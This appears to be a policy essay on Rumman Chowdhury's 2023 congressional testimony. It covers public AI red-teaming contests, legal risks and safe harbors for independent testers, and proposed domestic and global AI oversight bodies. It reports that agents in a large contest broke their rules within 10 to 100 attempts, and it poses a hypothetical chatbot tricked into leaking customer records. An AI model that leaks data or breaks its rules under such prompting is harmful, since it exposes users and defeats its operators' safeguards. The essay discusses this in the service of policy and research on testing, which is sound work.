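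Singapore's government worked with Humane Intelligence on a red teaming challenge in late 2024 because, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), most red teaming had a Western focus. Participants from nine Asian countries tested models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. The second round brought together more than 80 people from 14 countries and tested whether AI applications leaked data, according to *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) by IMDA, the Singaporean agency in charge.

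The largest of these exercises targeted AI agents, which can take actions such as sending emails as well as answer questions. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red teaming contests, held it with the UK's AI Security Institute over a month in spring 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models. Only 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded, but an attacker can easily try again. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the researchers' later paper, found that nearly all the agents broke their rules for most of the harmful behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

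Public contests have become better at counting failures and at reaching people who don't usually test AI systems, but they still mostly test what companies agree to make available. Chowdhury wrote that red teaming under a company's control was "necessary but insufficient", so she also wanted legal protection for people who test without a company's invitation.

### Testing without permission

Suppose a researcher with an ordinary account finds that a cleverly worded request makes a company's chatbot reveal other customers' records. The company's terms forbid bypassing its safeguards, and the researcher never asked for permission. Reporting the flaw would help the customers, but it would also identify the researcher to a company that could sue.

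The first danger is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding one's authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people exceed their access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not by using permitted access for a bad purpose. The researcher was allowed to use the chatbot but not to see the records, and it isn't clear whether using prompts to extract them counts as entering an off-limits part of the computer.

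Criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act are unlikely, because in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a company can still sue a researcher under the act if it can show losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating what the researcher did.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) becomes relevant if the researcher breaks a technical lock, such as encryption, to examine the chatbot's software. The law restricts bypassing locks on copyrighted works, including software. An exemption for good-faith research into security flaws might protect someone looking for leaked records. Someone who breaks the same lock to test the model for racial bias has a weaker claim to the exemption, because bias isn't obviously a security flaw.

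States have their own computer crime laws, which Chowdhury said are often vaguer than the CFAA. In 2021, Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a journalist who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in a state website's source code, which any visitor could view in a browser. The local prosecutor declined to bring charges about four months later.

Finally, the company can stop the research immediately, without going to court, by closing the researcher's account. The image generation company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen, who had been showing that its system produced near-copies of film stills, and banned him again after he opened a new account.

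Chowdhury asked for three legal changes:

1. Existing protections for security researchers should explicitly cover AI, and any new AI regulation should allow independent security research.
2. Congress should reform the CFAA to reduce the risk of private lawsuits.
3. Researchers should have protection from state laws as well, since the federal improvements don't affect them.

The second request deals with what she considered one of the greatest risks, and a promise by prosecutors can't fulfill it. But the list omits account bans, the easiest way for a company to get rid of an unwelcome tester.

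Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had previously sponsored a bill to reform the CFAA. It was named after Aaron Swartz, an internet activist who died by suicide in 2013 while facing CFAA charges for downloading academic articles in bulk. Lofgren told the hearing that the bill failed because of large vested interests. She asked whether a narrower version might work, in which non-commercial testers would register with the government without needing a licence. According to the committee's transcript, Chowdhury called this "a great start", provided someone checked that the testers were non-commercial.

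Registration would be quick and wouldn't require officials to judge a tester's skill. But a "non-commercial" requirement is wrong for Chowdhury's programme, because she wanted to pay testers and build a profession. A paid auditor may also be more careful than an unpaid hobbyist. Registration would also miss people who find a flaw by accident, as Madland did, and have no reason to register beforehand.

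### Safe harbor proposals

A safe harbor is a promise or rule that people who test in good faith won't be sued, prosecuted or banned. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to commit voluntarily not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows established practices for disclosing security flaws. They also asked companies not to close researchers' accounts for such research, a protection missing from Chowdhury's list. Longpre and colleagues insisted that companies should not have sole discretion to decide what good faith means, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed. A company with that discretion could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it.

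In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress rejected researchers' request for a DMCA exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Justice Department had supported wider protection, but the Register of Copyrights, who advises on exemptions, recommended against this one. The Register accepted that the research mattered but concluded that the main obstacles were companies' bans and terms of service, not the rule on technical locks. The decision was a setback for Chowdhury's first request. It also suggests that she had put too much weight on copyright law and too little on terms of service, since an exemption wouldn't have reopened a closed account.

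*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, turned to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It called for standard report forms, company programs that accept reports of all kinds of AI flaws and protect the people who send them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. A central body makes sense because a trick that works on one model often works on others, and a tester may have told only one company.

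Companies have since offered protection mostly on their own terms. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for defeating the biological safeguards on one of its products, but it chose the participants and required them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. HackerOne, which had hosted Twitter's bounty, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith testing of its own systems, promises not to sue, and relaxes terms of service that would restrict the testing. This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

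Portugal went further in December 2025 by changing its cybercrime law. Security researchers now escape punishment if they report a flaw immediately, do only what is necessary to find it, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data they obtained. The law concerns security in general, so a researcher studying bias would still have to argue that it applied.

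### Telling testers from attackers

One objection to a safe harbor is that malicious users could exploit it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon can claim to be doing research, and the company sees the same messages either way. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked Chowdhury how policy could distinguish ethical hackers from bad ones. Chowdhury said there was "a very clear difference", because ethical hackers often report the flaw to the company first and ask for a fix.

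The difference between a good-faith tester and a criminal becomes clear only afterwards, when a court can examine their conduct. A judge can ask whether the person reported the flaw promptly, took no more data than necessary, and gave the company time to respond. Someone who sold the records or demanded money would fail that test and remain liable, so a legal safe harbor based on conduct gives criminals little help.

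It is less useful to a company deciding whether to close an account today. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting an independent body, such as a university, vouch for researchers in advance, and giving anyone who loses an account a proper appeal. Lofgren's register could serve a similar purpose if it recorded who was testing what, and not only whether they were making money.

A few kinds of test create risks that good conduct afterwards can't remove. If a model gives someone workable instructions for making a pathogen, that person still has them after reporting the flaw. For such tests, it is reasonable to vet people first and keep the details secret, as OpenAI did. Those precautions would be excessive for someone checking whether a chatbot gives worse legal advice in Spanish, and requiring them for every test would stop most of the public testing that Chowdhury wanted.

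## The government bodies she proposed and the response to her testimony

Outside testing needs somebody in government to pay the testers, settle disputes over access and act on the faults they report. In her third and fourth recommendations, Chowdhury proposed a domestic body and a global one that could do some of this work. No member of the committee asked her about the domestic body, but several asked how much of her programme would be voluntary for companies, which she had left vague.

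### The Office of Responsible Use of Technology

In her written statement, Chowdhury proposed a domestic body that would promote "interoperable" approaches to licensing and oversight, study how AI systems affect Americans, spread good practice among agencies, and represent the American approach to responsible technology at home and abroad. It would also lend staff and services to existing regulators to supplement their expertise in their own fields.

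Suppose a company sells similar risk-scoring software to banks and hospitals. A banking regulator and a health regulator might each demand their own tests. The Office could help them agree on one set of tests and lend both the same specialists to read the results. The company would save money, and the regulators wouldn't have to compete for the few trained auditors. But Chowdhury did not specify the Office's budget, staff size or place in the government, so it is hard to tell how much of this the Office could do.

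She also described its powers in two ways. In writing she called it a "technology oversight body", but she asked the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology for a "non-regulatory technology body", according to the committee's transcript. She did not explain the change. The second wording probably sounded safer to a committee whose chairman had just warned against overregulation. It was also familiar, because the committee oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency that had published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks five months earlier.

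The Office couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, but it would still be useful when working for an agency that can. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against discrimination at work, can subpoena an employer's records, and the Office's statisticians could then analyse them. The Office's own research would be harder. To find out how hiring software treats applicants in general, it would need records from employers that no agency is investigating, and those employers could refuse, as they can refuse an independent researcher.

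Only one of Chowdhury's two foreign models works with a regulator that can fine platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency can't issue fines itself, but it employs scientists who help the European Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, and the Commission can. The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on whose board Chowdhury sat, advised the British government but wasn't backed by a regulator with comparable powers. The government disbanded the centre's advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit the following February. The European centre seems the better model, but copying it would require a formal link to American regulators, and Chowdhury didn't describe one.

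Murdick described a stronger body at the same hearing. He said that if Congress decided to license AI software, it would probably have to update the powers of existing agencies and might need a new one. The new agency could check how the others were overseeing AI, direct people with a problem to the right office, and fill the gaps between regulators. An office that only lends staff to other agencies can't fill gaps where no agency has authority.

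### An "IAEA for AI"

In April 2023, Chowdhury published an article in Wired outlining an "IAEA for AI", a reference to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something similar when he testified to Congress in May. In her statement to the committee, Chowdhury added a test for what such a body should handle by asking, "What is the climate change of AI?" She meant problems that cross borders and are too big for any one company, country or group. She wanted to leave everything else to national governments, which she thought were generally better at spotting local problems.

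She set five conditions for the global body:

1. It should address only the biggest cross-national problems.
2. Governments, civil society and corporations should all take part.
3. It should promote benefit to society and human flourishing.
4. It should design solutions, "not simply admire the problem".
5. It should have some power of enforcement where appropriate.

The fifth condition is surprising because the domestic office would have no enforcement power, and enforcement is usually harder internationally, where a country can decline to join. Chowdhury didn't say what the penalties would be or who would impose them. The second condition makes enforcement harder still, because AI companies would help run the organisation policing them, whereas the IAEA's members are states.

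Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat who had written to the secretary of state the day before about international AI guardrails, asked which problems most needed global oversight. Chowdhury listed information integrity, the protection of democratic values and institutions, child sexual abuse material, and radicalisation. She said organisations outside government already worked on problems like these, but in her view there was no way to identify the biggest ones and decide how to work on them together.

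Nuclear-style inspection doesn't suit propaganda or child sexual abuse material. An inspector can count fuel rods and compare the total with the operator's records because nuclear material is physical and scarce. Propaganda requires no rare material, and governments disagree about what counts as propaganda. They agree much more about child sexual abuse material, but fighting it depends mostly on police cooperation and removing images quickly.

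The think tank CIRSD lists Chowdhury and Altman among the comparison's supporters, and Bill Drexel, Michael Depp and Ian J. Stewart among the nuclear experts who argued against it. One difficulty is that AI models are software, so someone can copy a model's parameters without leaving anything missing for an inspector to notice. Another is the agency's record. North Korea, for example, expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. In *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, Watson rejects the model because of that record.

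Supporters can reply that the chips needed to train the largest models are physical and scarce. Matheny told the committee that about 90% of the most advanced ones came from Taiwan. He also wanted companies to report very large computing clusters and any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. An international inspectorate could check these reports against chip sales. It could do little about a finished model that someone had already copied, but it could find out who was training the next one. Nuclear inspections are one of several reasons that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s.

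This reply works much better for Matheny's worries about cyber and biological weapons than for Chowdhury's list. Her argument would have been clearer without the reference to the IAEA. The climate comparison suggests a scientific panel that establishes the facts, which is a different kind of body from an inspectorate and much easier to create.

Other advocates of a global body disagreed on its form. According to *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, the British prime minister Rishi Sunak wanted something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where governments do research together. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* proposed a United Nations agency to help decide which AI products could be sold, a stronger power than any Chowdhury specified. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) grouped the proposals by four functions, including sharing scientific knowledge, setting common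 standards, and giving poorer countries access to the benefits. Chowdhury's five conditions could fit any of those three functions.

Membership is a problem for all of them. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* recommends starting with willing states, scientific institutions, civil society and responsible companies, because waiting for every country would lead to paralysis. Chowdhury wanted a similar mix. This approach would get the work started, but the countries and companies that most need supervision have the least reason to volunteer.

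### Voluntary guidelines and binding rules

Bonamici asked Chowdhury whether there could be a universal ethical standard for AI. Chowdhury said no, because people disagree and ethics change, and recommended a flexible framework for writing ethical guidelines. Bonamici's time had run out, so she asked for a yes or no on whether that would be voluntary, and Chowdhury said yes.

Darrell Issa, a California Republican, immediately challenged the answer. Chowdhury began to explain that rules could be voluntary in general but that high-risk and high-impact cases were different. Issa interrupted, "We don't do voluntary here in Congress." Chowdhury pointed out that American regulation depends on context, as in finance. Issa moved on to copyright before she could say what she would require of a high-risk system.

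Some of Chowdhury's other answers suggest that she wanted voluntary ethical guidelines in addition to binding law. She told Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, that existing laws prohibit certain outcomes regardless of the technology that produces them, and that new laws should cover whatever the existing ones miss. When Eric Sorensen, an Illinois Democrat, asked how to audit AI, she directed him to the Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest platforms. Combining guidelines with law is reasonable, but anyone who heard only her exchange with Bonamici could have concluded that she wanted the whole programme to be optional.

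Lofgren asked Chowdhury about licensing. Lofgren doubted that Congress knew enough to decide who should get permission to build AI, and leaned towards registration, which only requires telling the authority. Chowdhury replied that heavy licensing would stop students from experimenting for fun. She suggested requiring a licence only above a certain scale of impact, measured, for example, by number of users.

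Chowdhury also raised scale when Issa questioned whether training AI on copyrighted books could count as fair use, the legal exception that allows some copying without permission. She said that such training differed from a person learning from a borrowed book, because she could not affect hundreds of millions of people as these models can. The Digital Services Act similarly reserves its strictest duties for the largest services.

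Counting users makes sense for a social network, where a fault does more damage as the audience grows. But nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release, and a model that could help make a biological weapon is dangerous even with one user. Matheny's measure, the computing used in training, is available before the model exists. It would, however, miss a small program that wrongly denies people medical care, which is the kind of harm Chowdhury wanted Congress to concentrate on. A law could use both measures, since they catch different risks.

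Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, made a different case against licensing at a hearing that December, published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024). Ho argued that allowing only a few companies to develop general-purpose models would obstruct safety research and concentrate power. Chowdhury's threshold protects students but does not address this objection, because Ho was worried about concentration among the largest developers. He preferred compulsory reporting of AI harms, like that already used for medical devices. Reporting would give regulators evidence without letting them choose who may build a model, but only after harm had occurred.

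### Reactions to the June testimony

Members of both parties praised Chowdhury. Foushee said she was struck by Chowdhury's line about governance and innovation, and McCormick said Chowdhury had made the most insightful comments so far. He particularly liked her warning against treating technology as humanity's saviour, but he added that the government wouldn't save anyone either, so his praise hardly amounted to an endorsement of the two new government bodies she proposed.

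The chairman's view of AI regulation doesn't seem to have changed. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, from October 2023, Lucas (2023) recalled that the committee had discussed at its last AI hearing, apparently the one in June, how rushing to regulate could damage innovation and American leadership. Chowdhury had called the general form of that idea a myth in her opening statement. Lucas still wanted AI to develop in a "safe and trustworthy manner", wording that partly overlapped with hers.

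The industry group TechNet welcomed the hearing the same day and asked for regulation that "strengthens, not stifles" innovation, but did not mention Chowdhury. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned with American interests* led with Delangue. Three days after the hearing, Hendrix (2023) published the full discussion in *Transcript* on the site Tech Policy Press.

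There is little clear evidence that Chowdhury's testimony was influential. CIRSD mentions her in connection with the IAEA idea, but she had been promoting it since April, so the mention isn't evidence of a response to her testimony. The official record includes the other four witnesses' written answers to follow-up questions but none from her, and it doesn't explain why. The testimony may still have had an effect, because congressional staff can use an idea without citing it. But a later policy that resembles one of her recommendations is weak evidence that she inspired it, especially when Matheny or others had asked for the same thing.

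### Her return to the House

Chowdhury testified again on 6 December 2023, this time as the Democrats' witness at a House Oversight subcommittee hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. She told the subcommittee that in June few people outside cybersecurity had known about red teaming, and that the order mentioned it 15 times. She attributed the change partly to White House support for the DEF CON exercise, which is plausible, though AI companies were red teaming their models before the exercise.

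The order also differed from Chowdhury's testimony on red teaming. It required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government and share their safety test results. In June she had called testing under a company's control insufficient, and requiring companies to share results doesn't make the testers independent. The order's reporting threshold was closer to Matheny's testimony than to hers, since he had given the Science Committee the same number, 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

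In her spoken testimony in December, Chowdhury asked Congress to fund NIST, where the government was setting up an AI Safety Institute, and told members that Britain had earmarked £100 million for its own. She said the American institute should stay at NIST and study bias and social harm as well as future risks. Internationally, she recommended funding open projects that anyone could use, as Singapore was doing. She no longer asked for an Office of Responsible Use of Technology or a global agency. Her December requests were more modest than those in June and much easier to carry out, because NIST already existed.

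She also proposed a minimum standard for federal agencies that want to use AI. An agency would first have to determine whether buying the system would achieve more than spending the same money on improving what it already had. For example, an agency with a backlog of benefit claims would compare a $10 million AI system with $10 million worth of extra caseworkers. The agency would then have to work with NIST to design measures of the system's effect on people, and have a plan for finding bias through methods such as public red teaming. This was one of her best proposals because it gives officials a definite question to answer before they buy anything and needs no new institution.

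Summer Lee, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked whether fears about artificial general intelligence and existential risk were well-founded. "In short, no," Chowdhury said, and listed discrimination in policing, health care and finance as the real concerns. Her answer was more sweeping than her recommendation that the Safety Institute study future risks.

### Her later work

Chowdhury later became the first US Science Envoy for Artificial Intelligence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Rumman Chowdhury*. She also founded Humane Intelligence Public Benefit Corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose that builds tools for evaluating generative AI. She therefore now has a commercial interest in demand for the evaluations she recommends. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence has a different executive director, Mala Kumar, according to Aspen Digital's *Mala Kumar*.

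Her main argument has changed little. On the podcast TechSurge, she called evaluation the most overlooked lever in AI development and said companies pay too little attention to who defines a "good" result and which risks they measure. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rumman Chowdhury* lists a June 2025 warning against letting AI do one's thinking. That warning concerns users' habits, which a model audit would not detect.

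On her website, Rumman Chowdhury says she champions a "right to repair" AI systems. The phrase comes from owners of phones and tractors who want to fix them without depending on the manufacturer. A right to repair AI goes further than the access she requested in 2023, which would have let outsiders find a fault but left the company to decide whether to fix it.

### Later institutions and bills

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, which ended its red teaming rules. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It stayed at NIST, as Chowdhury had wanted, but without the broad focus on bias and social harm she had asked for. An institution that rests on an executive order is easy to redirect, which is a good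 reason to take the matter to Congress, as she did.

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, Transformer reported that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which amounts to licensing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended harm to outsiders.

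All three go well beyond a non-regulatory office. They also deal with the most capable models, whereas Chowdhury's examples were mostly ordinary systems that make bad decisions about people. A regulator with the power to block a frontier model might never examine a hospital's scheduling software. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would come from the government, while Chowdhury also wanted to let in universities and civil society groups.

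The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel on AI. It resembles the body suggested by Chowdhury's question about climate, but it can only assess evidence, not enforce anything. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI* (2026). The panel can publish its findings without American support, but an "IAEA for AI" would need access to American companies to inspect them, so the vote is a worse sign for that proposal than for the panel.

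On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his office described as covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Chowdhury had asked for independent checks and beneficial use in 2023. Britain plans to seek agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. But the G20 is a forum for governments, so companies and civil society would not have the seats Chowdhury wanted for them unless Britain finds another way to include them.
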